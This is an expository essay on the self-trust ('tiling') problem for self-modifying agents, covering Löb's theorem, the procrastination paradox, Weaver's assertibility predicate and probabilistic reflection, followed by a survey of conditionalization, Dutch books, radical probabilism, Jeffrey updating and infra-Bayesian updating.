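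Each step of this reasoning relies on a later one, and there is no last step. With a deadline, the agent would have to press the button at the final step, and the earlier predictions would be correct. Fallenstein and Soares point out that Löb's theorem also helps here, because it prevents an agent based on standard set theory from completing the argument for waiting, so the agent presses the button immediately. A good solution should let the agent accept its copy without letting it procrastinate.

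### Repairs that keep classical logic

The simplest repair uses a series of theories. T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, its descendant uses T₀ and can't approve another. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. Even an agent that started above all the finite levels would have to choose a finite level for its successor.

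The descendants also become worse at mathematics. For example, Peano Arithmetic can prove, for any given starting number, that the Goodstein sequence from that number eventually reaches zero. It cannot prove this for all starting numbers, but it can if we add axioms stating that its theorems are true. A descendant without those axioms cannot prove the general result.

Simply reversing the order, so that each theory trusts the next one up, fails because T₀ can convert any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising all the level numbers by one. By trusting T₁, it would then be trusting itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by making the trust at each level n conditional on n not encoding a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T₀ can prove that this condition holds for any particular level, but not for all of them. The resulting theories are consistent, and none falls below a fixed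 level of strength. However, T₀ also proves that the condition fails at some level, so an agent that uses T₀ believes that set theory is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a better series, in which every theory proves only truths. Each theory trusts the next about claims of the form "at every step t, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. One such claim is "at every step t, the AI has not yet destroyed the world". The agents cannot use this trust to justify waiting, because "the button is pressed at some step" does not have this form. The restriction seems reasonable for safety guarantees, though it leaves out many other goals.

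Another idea is to require every agent in the line to act only on proofs in T and to build only successors that obey the same requirement. A parent can check this in a successor's code without proving that T's theorems are true. One reader of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper who suggested this also worried that it would prevent all later agents from improving their logic. A descendant that found good reasons to accept a new axiom or give up a classical rule could not build a successor that did so.

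### Four failures of trust

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changes the logic instead. He starts with a machine that reasons in a theory S and is allowed to perform some action once it has proved a sentence A. He describes four situations in which the machine seems to know enough to act but is not allowed to.

- **Naturalistic trust:** The machine builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine cannot infer A from the report. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.
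- **Reflective trust:** The machine proves that S has a proof of A, but the proof is too long to write out.
- **Reflectively coherent trust:** The machine needs to show that every number has some property F. It proves that, for each number n, S proves "n has F", but it can't get from there to the general claim.
- **Disjunctive trust:** The machine proves "A, or S proves A". Either half should be good enough, but it cannot prove either half separately.

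A designer can fix the first two by letting the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A, but this does not fix the others. We also cannot strengthen S so that it can always go from "for each n, S proves that n has a property" to "every n has the property". Suppose a number has property F if it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that, for each n, S proves "n has F". If n does not encode such a proof, a finite check will confirm this. If it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including "n has F". If S could now infer that every number has F, it would prove its own consistency.

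Letting the machine ignore the words "S proves" when it decides what to do could lead it to act on false statements, though this might seem simpler than changing the logic. For example, Peano Arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Removing the references to proof turns this into "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### A predicate for what we may assert

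Weaver's solution adds the predicate "is assertible" to S. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which in mathematics means a proof in the informal sense rather than a derivation in one particular system. The predicate has six axioms.

1. "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is assertible.
2. "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B are both assertible.
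3. If "n has F" is assertible for some number n, then "some number has F" is assertible.
4. "Every number has F" is assertible exactly when "n has F" is assertible for each n.
5. If A and "if A then B" are both assertible, then B is assertible.
6. If A, then A is assertible.

Weaver calls the last axiom capture. He leaves out its converse, release, which states that if A is assertible, then A. He argues that accepting release in general would be circular, because it implies that every proof is sound, including proofs that use release.

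Weaver uses intuitionistic logic only where it is needed, dropping "A or not-A" as an axiom for sentences about assertibility but keeping it for sentences of ordinary arithmetic. The machine can therefore still do classical mathematics.

To see what these choices achieve, let N be the sentence "N is not assertible".

1. Suppose N. Then N is not assertible.
2. By capture, N is assertible.
3. These contradict each other, so not-N.
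4. By capture, not-N is assertible.

A classical reasoner would conclude from line 3 that N is assertible, but an intuitionist can conclude only that it is not the case that N is not assertible, so the argument stops there.

Adding release would produce a contradiction. If N were assertible, then N would hold by release, which line 3 rules out. So N is not assertible. But that is N itself, which contradicts line 3.

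Excluded middle would cause trouble too, because the system could then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Suppose N is either assertible or not assertible. If it is assertible, then by line 4 both N and not-N are assertible, so 0 = 1 is assertible. If it is not assertible, then N holds, which contradicts line 3, so everything follows, including that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver needs both to weaken the logic and to leave out release. Intuitionistic logic alone doesn't block the ordinary liar, because the usual rules for "true" include a counterpart of release.

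### What the machine can and cannot prove about itself

The extended system, S+, has one more axiom, which states that all the system's other axioms are assertible. The first of Weaver's two theorems about S+ is that it proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. The argument goes through an arbitrary proof in S+ line by line. The axioms are assertible, and modus ponens never leads from assertible sentences to one that isn't.

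According to the second theorem, if the axioms of S are true of the whole numbers and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S+ does not prove A. It also does not prove "A is assertible", "it is assertible that A is assertible", or any longer sentence of this kind.

Weaver then adds the box rule, under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine infers that A is assertible and acts. The same reasoning handles a proof that is too long to write out. If S+ proves "n has F" for each n, each of these sentences is assertible, so by axiom 4 the general claim is assertible. If the machine proves "A, or S+ proves A", then A is assertible in either case, by capture if A holds and by the first theorem if S+ proves A.

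This doesn't get around Löb's theorem. S+ can prove that its own consistency is assertible, but without release it cannot conclude that it is consistent. The box rule makes the machine act as if it accepted release, but keeps release out of its proofs, where it would cause a contradiction. If the logic a machine has adopted is whatever logic determines what it acts on, this machine has adopted more than S+ contains.

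The arrangement is safe if the axioms of S are true. The machine can then never have permission to act on both A and not-A, because if it did, capture and axiom 5 would give a proof of one of the sentences about 0 = 1 that the second theorem excludes. But the machine cannot prove that its axioms are true, so the designer has to be confident of this on other grounds. Consistency is not enough, as Weaver shows by adding to Peano Arithmetic the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting theory is consistent, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, so the box rule would let the machine act on any sentence.

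The box rule also works only for an assistant that proves theorems. A successor that acts for itself is harder to handle because its parent must approve all its judgements in advance. Weaver suggests preventing the successor from acting, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. For designers who want to avoid these restrictions, he offers a construction that uses a series of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one larger than the next. Agent 1 may act if it proves that its action would make "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, where assertible twice over means that it is assertible that the statement is assertible. Agent 2 needs only κ₂ levels, one fewer. Agent 1 can prove that whatever agent 2 proves is assertible, which supplies the extra level, so agent 1 may activate agent 2. Every agent in the series uses the same system, and none is weaker than its parent.

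Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever in this way, but the axioms describing such a sequence are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a more standard solution. The construction also seems open to the procrastination paradox. Activating another agent counts as acting, so each agent could activate the next one without any of them pressing the button.

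### Weaver's 2025 system

*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) presents ATM, a system that combines assertibility with a truth predicate applying to the system's own sentences. ATM does not assume that every grammatical sentence has a meaning. If A is meaningful, then it is assertible that A holds exactly when A is true. ATM also allows a limited form of release, in which someone who has proved that A is assertible may infer A, but someone who has only supposed that A is assertible may not. Weaver proves that ATM is consistent.

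ATM proves that the liar sentence is not meaningless, and that if it is meaningful, then 0 = 1 is assertible. In classical logic, these two results would imply that 0 = 1 is assertible. In intuitionistic logic, "not meaningless" does not imply "meaningful", so whether 0 = 1 is assertible remains open.

However, adding to ATM the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible produces a contradiction. Weaver takes this to mean that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, and says this is exactly why he does not adopt release as an axiom. The 2013 axioms have the same consequence. If N is assertible, so is 0 = 1. So if 0 = 1 is not assertible, neither is N, and then N holds, which line 3 of the earlier argument rules out. A machine using S+ can therefore prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't consistently believe that contradictions are never assertible, which is a serious limitation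 for a system meant to support trust.

ATM also cannot yet describe self-modifying agents. It has no numbers and no words for "every" or "some", so it cannot express the claim that all its theorems are assertible.

### Keeping trust and giving up explosion

An unfinished paraconsistent proposal takes nearly the opposite approach. It would let the agent prove "if the system proves A, then A" for every A, so that a parent could trust a child with the same logic. By Löb's theorem, a classical system with this principle would prove every sentence. The proposal uses arithmetic based on Priest's LP and relies on results showing that LP can include a similar principle for truth without every sentence following. Its author inferred that Löb's argument must fail somewhere in LP but was unsure where.

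Whether changing the logic blocks Löb's argument depends on what "if" means. In LP, if we define "if A then B" as "not-A or B", modus ponens fails, and so does Löb's argument. But this also makes the trust useless, because an agent could know that the system proves A, and that if the system proves A then A, and still be unable to infer A.

The agent therefore needs a different conditional that allows modus ponens. Löb's argument twice uses the supposition that T proves K, first to obtain K and then to obtain "T proves K". A logic can block this by not allowing the step from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". The draft notes that a conditional allowing this step leads to Curry's paradox, but suggests the conditional of a three-valued logic called RM3. RM3's truth table allows both this step and modus ponens, so the suggestion does not seem to work. A weaker conditional might, but someone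 would have to show that it leaves enough arithmetic for an agent to reason about its successors.

One reader of the draft asked whether a proof that an action achieves the goal would give any assurance that it does. A contradiction doesn't make a paraconsistent system prove everything, but the system may still prove falsehoods, and the procrastination paradox shows how an agent could act on one. The reader asked whether the system's proofs were reliable for any class of sentences. If not, the agent might do no better than one that uses classical arithmetic with an axiom asserting its own consistency, and can therefore prove anything.

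Another reader questioned the suggestion that an agent could respond sensibly when it noticed a contradiction. The agent acts as soon as it finds a suitable proof, and its design includes no step for noticing contradictions. A designer could require a proof that the action consistently achieves the goal, but "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. Suppose the agent must also prove that the action does not prevent the goal. In LP, that sentence could be both true and false, so the action could still prevent the goal despite the proof. The author replied that the new requirement might work because it needs only the value "true and not false", which LP has. But we use that value to describe LP from outside, and a sentence of LP cannot in general guarantee that its own value is "true and not false".

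### Nearly exact self-knowledge

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept classical logic and weakened the agent's knowledge of itself. Their agent assigns probabilities to sentences, including ones about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a system like arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

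An agent that knew all its probabilities exactly could not consistently give any probability to the sentence M, "the agent's credence in M is below ½". Christiano and his colleagues require slightly less self-knowledge. If the agent's probability for a sentence is strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent must be certain that it is. The agent can then give M a probability of ½. It is certain that this probability is within any margin of ½ greater than zero, such as between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but not whether it is below ½.

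This seems a much smaller sacrifice than changing the logic, since an agent rarely needs to know its own probabilities exactly. But the result shows only that suitable probabilities exist and gives no way to compute them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the LessWrong post that presented the draft, says that Löb's theorem remains an obstacle until someone provides a computable version and shows how a self-modifying agent would use it. Logical induction later provided computable credences with similar approximate self-knowledge.

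The procrastination paradox is harder to solve. Fallenstein and Soares report that it affects the probabilistic system in almost the same form as systems based on proof. The discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the same failure in reflective oracles, another device for letting agents reason about agents like themselves. It distinguishes between a system that is consistent and one that proves only truths. An agent can believe forever that someone will eventually press the button, and no observation at any step will contradict that belief. Making the margin smaller does not help, because the agent's mistake is not about the exact value of a probability.

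Neither a change of logic nor a small loss of self-knowledge therefore seems enough. Each can prevent the contradiction that self-trust creates, if the details work out, but an agent also needs a reason to finish its task rather than pass it on. A deadline could provide that reason in classical logic, and so could a goal that each agent has to meet for itself.

### Research since 2025

Goals of the second kind appear in *Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025. It describes a program that is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the line of successors to accept the chocolate. A program counts as good if every possible chain of successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate. If the first program accepts only successors that it can prove are good, then by Löb's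 theorem it cannot prove that it is good itself, so it rejects its own copy.

The post redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in this same sense. The program accepts a successor only when it has such a proof, so it can easily show that it meets the new definition, and it accepts its copy. This solution changes neither the logic nor its axioms. But to conclude that every program in the line will accept the chocolate, we still have to trust the theory in which the programs find their proofs.

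The program also rejects some successors that seem safe. For example, it rejects a program that accepts its own successor after proving that a proof of that successor's goodness exists, without finding the proof. This is close to Weaver's problem of reflective trust. The post describes its method as brittle and notes that someone had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

Demski, working with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, studies agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would leave themselves unchanged. Demski's agents use updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

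In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends on what it does and not on how it is built. This is easy to prove, but we learn little about trust from it, because the agent never has to rely on a decision it has not yet made. In another version, the agent chooses each response when it needs it. Demski proves a similar result for this version under stronger assumptions. One is that, before making a later choice, the agent values that choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew which option was best. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

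*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by allowing the agent's estimate to be too low by some amount ε. The agent might then prefer to modify itself, but the strength of that preference would be at most ε. The agent would become stable as it learns only if the error shrank toward zero for all the modifications it could make, which the argument does not guarantee.

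Demski would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, and suggests extra conditions that might make this possible, but has not proved that they are enough. Some researchers doubt that all this is necessary. Some of them point out that people routinely prove things about how programs behave despite the theoretical limits. Others would accept an AI with a fixed top level as long as the levels beneath it could become very capable.

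The theorem for agents that choose one response at a time also covers only self-modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation. It does not establish whether the agent would keep its logic, or its rule for updating its beliefs, if it could change those too.

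## Changing how beliefs are represented and updated

An agent that could rewrite its updating rule would need a reason to keep conditionalization. The probability axioms do not provide one, because they constrain credences only at a single time. An agent with coherent credences on Monday and very different coherent credences on Tuesday breaks no axiom. The best-known argument for conditionalization therefore uses bets placed at different times. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973.

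### The bets behind conditionalization

Suppose an agent will check a barometer tomorrow morning. It has credence 0.5 that the barometer will have fallen, and credence 0.8 that it will rain given a fall. If the agent sees that the barometer has fallen, its credence in rain should move to 0.8 by conditionalization, but it plans to move to 0.6. With these numbers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's recipe for exploiting such a plan works as follows.

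1. Tonight the agent pays 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains.
2. It pays 40 cents for a ticket that pays 80 cents if the barometer does not fall.
3. It pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls.
4. If the barometer has fallen by morning, the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on rain from the agent for 60 cents.

Each price is fair by the agent's credences at the time. The agent spends 90 cents tonight. If the barometer does not fall, it gets back 80 cents and loses 10. If the barometer falls, it gets 20 cents from the third ticket and 60 cents for the ticket it sells. If it then rains, the agent owes a dollar, but its first ticket also pays a dollar. So it loses 10 cents in this case too.

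To choose these bets, the bookmaker has to know tonight that the agent's new credence will be too low. If the agent moved to 0.9 instead, the last ticket would cost the bookmaker 90 cents and the agent would gain 20 cents. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) lists this knowledge among the argument's assumptions. A bookmaker who adds a side bet can sometimes manage with less knowledge, if the agent has a definite credence that it will shift in a particular way. But the argument shows at most that an agent should not plan to depart from conditionalization. It does not apply to an agent that has no plan and changes its mind in a way nobody could foresee.

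The argument also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups, and an honest assistant will reveal either that cup 1 is empty or that cup 3 is. If the agent conditionalizes on either report, its credence that the ball is under cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket from the agent for 33 cents now, which pays $1 if the ball is under cup 2, and sell it back for 50 cents after the report. According to the encyclopedia, Dmitri Gallow made the general point that overlapping evidence exposes even conditionalizers to a sure loss.

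The agent can avoid this loss by conditionalizing on which cup the assistant chose to reveal. If the assistant tosses a fair coin to decide whenever the ball is under cup 2, the agent's credence in cup 2 stays at 1/3 whichever cup the assistant reveals. So it matters how an agent describes its evidence, and conditionalization does not determine the description.

Lewis also assumed that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Rescorla shows that this assumption is unnecessary. If the agent and the bookmaker become certain of the same thing, even something false, a modified set of bets guarantees a loss for any agent who plans to depart from conditionalization. However, the bookmaker still has to know the direction of the departure.

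### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed radical probabilism, the view that conditionalization is only one of many rational ways to change one's mind. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) explains it by dividing the standard view into five assumptions.

1. A rational agent can have different beliefs at different times.
2. At any one time, its credences obey the probability axioms.
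3. It changes its beliefs only because of observations, which are propositions that it learns.
4. Once it has learned an observation, it is certain of it.
5. Learning X does not change its credences conditional on X. Demski calls this rigidity.

The last two assumptions give the formula for conditionalization. Once the agent is certain of X, its credence in B equals its credence in B given X, which by rigidity is the same as it was before the agent became certain of X. Under the third assumption, nothing else can rationally change the agent's beliefs.

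Jeffrey keeps the first two assumptions and replaces the others with a ban on Dutch books. A rational agent can then move from almost any coherent credences to almost any others, although it can't raise a credence of 0.

One reason to drop the fourth assumption is that experience often makes us more confident without making us certain of anything we can put into words. Someone who glimpses a cloth in dim light might become 80 percent confident that it is red. To treat this as conditionalization, we need a proposition that the person learned with certainty and accounts for the 80 percent. In a debate that Demski imagines, a defender of the standard view suggests a proposition about the light reaching the eye, and then one about the activity of cells in the retina. But people have no detailed knowledge of either.

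Demski's main reason for dropping rigidity is logical uncertainty. If I saw a convincing proof that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, I would need to think hard about what else to believe, and I might then change my conditional credences too, without observing anything further. Logical inductors change their credences in this way as they compute.

### Jeffrey updating and virtual evidence

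Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases in which an experience changes the agent's credence in A to some number c, but the agent's credences conditional on A and on not-A stay the same:

new credence in B = c × (old credence in B given A) + (1 − c) × (old credence in B given not-A).

When c is 1, this rule is ordinary conditionalization. An agent that plans to respond to uncertain evidence by any other rule is open to a Dutch book, for much the same reason as before.

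Suppose you look for two friends, Mia and Noah, in a dark room. They often go out together, so you start with a credence of 30 percent that both are there, 30 percent that neither is, 20 percent that only Mia is, and 20 percent that only Noah is. You glimpse someone who looks a little like Noah, and your credence that he is there rises from 50 to 60 percent. By Jeffrey's rule, you multiply both possibilities that include Noah by 60/50 and the other two by 40/50. A second glimpse then raises your credence that Mia is there to 60 percent.

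| | Start | Noah to 60% | Then Mia to 60% | Virtual evidence for both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 30% | 36% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Noah only | 20% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mia only | 20% | 16% | 18.5% | 19% |
| Neither | 30% | 24% | 20% | 19% |

You end with a credence of 61.5 percent in Noah and 60 percent in Mia. If the glimpses had come in the opposite order, these numbers would be reversed. The first glimpse had already raised Mia to 52 percent, so the second had less effect.

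The last column uses virtual evidence, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl advocated and Jeffrey also accepted. You decide how strongly the experience favours a claim, rather than what your new credence should be. Here each glimpse is 1.5 times as likely if the friend is there as if not, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2. You multiply "both" by 3 × 3, each friend alone by 3 × 2 and "neither" by 2 × 2, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. The order of the glimpses makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

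You can use this method without describing the evidence or having an earlier credence in it. In Demski's example, you want to know whether humans or aliens made an artefact. A metallurgist's tests favour humans by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's judgement favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two are independent, together they favour humans by 2 to 1. If your earlier odds were 3 to 1 for humans, they are now 6 to 1, even if you know nothing about metallurgy.

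### A coin without a fixed bias

Radical probabilism lets an agent change its credences in almost any way, but it has some requirements. One is convergence, which means that an agent's credence in a claim must eventually settle down, as a logical inductor's does.

Conditionalization doesn't guarantee convergence. Demski illustrates this with a coin that lands in runs whose lengths are powers of five, such as heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times and so on. An agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that its flips are independent, and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, conditionalization gives it credence (h + 1) / (n + 2) that the next flip will land heads.

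| Flips | Heads | Frequency of heads | Credence in heads next | Credence that the bias favours heads |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 31 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.82 | above 0.999 |
| 156 | 26 | 0.17 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| 781 | 651 | 0.83 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 3,906 | 651 | 0.17 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |

Each new run is more than four times as long as all the earlier ones together, so the frequency of heads keeps swinging between roughly 0.17 and 0.84, and the agent's predictions follow it. The agent is most confident of heads just as a long run of tails begins.

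The credences in the last column violate the convergence requirement because they all concern one claim, that the coin's bias favours heads. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on this claim whenever it cost less than 10 cents and sell it back whenever it cost more than 90. The swings in the predictions do not themselves violate the requirement, because each prediction concerns a different flip.

This is not an ordinary Dutch book, because all the agent's hypotheses imply that the swings will stop, and a bookmaker who didn't know the pattern could be left with a worthless ticket. The swings count as irrational only by a broader standard, such as the one that defines a logical inductor.

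A classical Bayesian can reply that the agent's hypotheses were too narrow. If they had included the powers-of-five pattern, the agent would soon have become confident of it. This works for this coin, but Demski points out that a critic can always look for another sequence that causes trouble for the new hypotheses. Even a fair coin causes trouble if the agent considers only biases of 1/3 and 2/3. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent's credences return to ½ each, and the next flip moves them to 1/3 and 2/3. With a fair coin the numbers become equal infinitely often, so the credences never settle.

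An agent's hypotheses cannot include an accurate model of every possible world. For example, two agents playing rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other perfectly and choose the winning move. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that some hypothesis is true, or at least better than all the others. Radical probabilism requires an agent's beliefs to converge without this assumption.

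It also requires calibration, at least in the version based on logical induction. If claims that an agent gives 80 percent probability turn out to be true 90 percent of the time, the agent should notice the pattern and raise its credences, even if it has no hypothesis that explains the error.

### Trusting one's later credences

Radical probabilism also includes a trust condition, under which an agent's credence today should equal the credence it expects to have later. The expected credence is the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives the example of an agent that thinks its credence in a claim is equally likely to become 0.6 or 0.2. Its credence now should be 0.4.

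Suppose the agent's credence is 0.5 instead. A bookmaker sells it a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true. The bookmaker also gives the agent 40 cents today, and in return the agent promises to pay an amount equal to its new credence tomorrow, such as 60 cents if that credence is 0.6. Tomorrow the bookmaker collects this amount and uses it to buy back the ticket. The agent has lost 10 cents, whichever way its credence moved. Here the bookmaker needs to find out the agent's new credence but doesn't need to predict it.

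Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle, Reflection, in 1984. It requires an agent's credence in A, given that its later credence in A will be r, to be r. In *Radical Probabilism*, Huttegger (2017) uses Reflection and a related principle to test whether a way of learning is consistent, even when the agent can't express what it learned as a proposition.

But sometimes people should not trust their later credences. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects six kinds of case. In one, you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99 percent confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection implies that you should already be 99 percent confident that you can fly. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget this meal, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection implies that your credence that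 you are having spaghetti tonight should be 0.1, but you should not lower it to that while you are looking at the plate.

Briggs's own example is more relevant to a reasoner that is considering new norms. In it, you are agnostic about God and may enrol at a university whose professors all think people can choose what to believe. You expect that studying there would make you a confident theist. That expectation is not evidence that God exists. Similarly, predicting which beliefs it would have under a different updating rule does not give a reasoner a reason to adopt those beliefs now.

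Briggs replaces Reflection with a qualified principle, which says that an agent should follow Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, assuming that she knows her own credences and that her possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. On this view, the bets against someone who violates Reflection reveal self-doubt, which can be reasonable. Rescorla objects that these bets don't guarantee a loss, because the agent may win if the bookmaker misjudges her later credence and fails to make the final trade.

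Zollman and Dorst show that much depends on what an agent knows about herself. Suppose an agent has credence ½ that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will become certain of heads, and if it lands tails, she will stay at ½. Her expected later credence is therefore ¾. A bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. If her price is still 50 cents the next day, the bookmaker knows that the coin landed tails and sells her two tickets at that price. The bookmaker gains 50 cents either way.

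She can escape this by noticing the price she is about to charge. If it is 50 cents, she can work out that the coin landed tails, and her credences then satisfy the trust condition. Zollman and Dorst conclude that if such an agent is known to act reliably on her credences, her violations of Reflection either are short-lived or can be exploited by a bookmaker who can respond to her actions. If her actions are a less reliable guide to her credences, the violations can last and may even be rational.

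Demski responds to the drug example by arguing that a reasoner should trust a good process of thinking, whatever beliefs it leads to, but need not trust beliefs acquired in other ways. You can expect to learn something from another hour of careful thought and still give no weight to what you would believe after taking the drug. Like two logical inductors, two radical probabilists need not trust each other. If one adopted the other's credences halfway through, the combined sequence of credences might not be rational by the standards of either.

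I think this is the right way to treat the drug, but the betting argument does not justify it. A person who knows they will take the drug is vulnerable to the same bets as someone who plans badly. Distinguishing the two requires a judgement about which processes count as good thinking, and Demski admits that people have no clear specification of what counts as good thinking for them.

### Conditionalizing on richer evidence

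Classical Bayesians can reply to the example of the cloth that an engineer can make a robot treat "the camera reported red" as its observation, which it can be certain of even if the camera is unreliable. The robot then uses ordinary conditionalization to infer the colour of the cloth. The dogmatic character in Demski's dialogue similarly refuses to design a machine whose updates follow no rule. Treating the camera's report as the observation is sensible for perception, but a similar approach does not help with longer thinking. A robot could try to conditionalize on "my calculation gave the answer 7", but if it met the usual standard of coherence, it would already have been certain what answer the calculation would give.

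A more general reply is that we can model any such change as conditionalization if we add enough detail to the agent's evidence. Suppose your credence that the cloth is red goes from 0.5 to 0.8. We add a proposition G, "I have an experience just like this one", which had a probability of 0.4 if the cloth was red and 0.1 if it was not. Conditionalizing on G gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), which is 0.8. We can find suitable probabilities for any single change over finitely many possibilities, provided that no credence rises from 0.

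*Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025) defends a method of this kind that the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed. The paper considers agents that first treat all outcomes as equally likely and then learn something that does not correspond to any set of those outcomes. For example, an agent might learn that a die averages 4.5, which is not a set of results from one roll. If we extend the model to long series of rolls, an average of 4.5 becomes an event on which the agent can conditionalize.

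Demski accepts that every update is Bayesian given the right virtual evidence, but doubts that describing updates this way is very useful. We chose the numbers 0.4 and 0.1 because they gave the new credence you already had, so they didn't help us work out what that credence should be.

The reply is stronger when we consider all the credences an agent might end up with. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) extends work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell and proves that we can model a change from an agent's present credences to a set of possible later ones as conditionalization exactly when the two satisfy a general form of Reflection. If an agent has credence 0.5 now and its only possible later credences are 0.8 and 0.9, we can't model the change this way, whatever evidence we add to the model, because no weighted average of 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.5. Classical Bayesians and radical probabilists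 can therefore agree that this pattern is irrational. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether an agent must calculate its new credences from its old ones.

Another complaint is that a theory that allows almost any update gives no guidance on how to reason. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) defends Jeffrey against this and against the charge that he could not treat credences as subjective and still consider some better than others. Convergence and trust give a reasoner some guidance, but they don't give a designer a method for calculating the next credence. Logical induction provides one, but it requires an enormous amount of computation.

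### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Radical probabilism changes how an agent may update its credences, but the agent still has a single credence in each claim. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in a series of posts in 2020, removes this restriction by allowing a hypothesis to be a set of probability functions. The agent judges a plan by its worst case, the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it.

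An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose every even-numbered flip of a coin lands heads, and the other flips follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to model. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the flips, so it may be wrong about the complicated ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability functions on which the even-numbered flips land heads. This hypothesis is true however the other flips land, and the agent can use it to bet safely on the flips it understands.

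The economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn example shows how the worst-case rule works. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. The agent's set contains every probability function that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is red is worth 33 cents, and one that pays $1 if it is black is worth nothing. The agent would therefore pay nothing for a ticket on black but would want at least 67 cents to sell one. The static Dutch book theorem assumes that each ticket has a single fair price, so it does not apply to this agent.

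Updating is harder with sets of probability functions because there are more rules to choose from. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) considers a rule under which an agent that learns B adopts every probability function that assigns B probability 1. The agent would then forget whatever else it had learned. Conditionalizing each function in the set separately avoids this, but it can make an agent abandon a good plan.

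Suppose the agent will receive $1 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent will learn this and choose a free ticket that pays $1 on either red or black. Before the draw, it compares the two plans. If it plans to choose red, it wins on red or yellow, which has a probability of only 1/3 in the worst case. If it plans to choose black, it wins on black or yellow, which always has a probability of 2/3. So it plans to choose black.

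The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditionalizes each function separately, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches.

Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents the switch. For each function, the agent keeps the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them. It also records how much it expected under that function from the outcomes it has now ruled out. If b is a function's probability for black, then yellow's probability is 2/3 − b.

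- **Black:** The ticket is worth b, and the record adds 2/3 − b. The total is 2/3 for every function.
- **Red:** The ticket is worth 1/3, and the record adds 2/3 − b. The total is 1 − b, which is 1/3 in the worst case.

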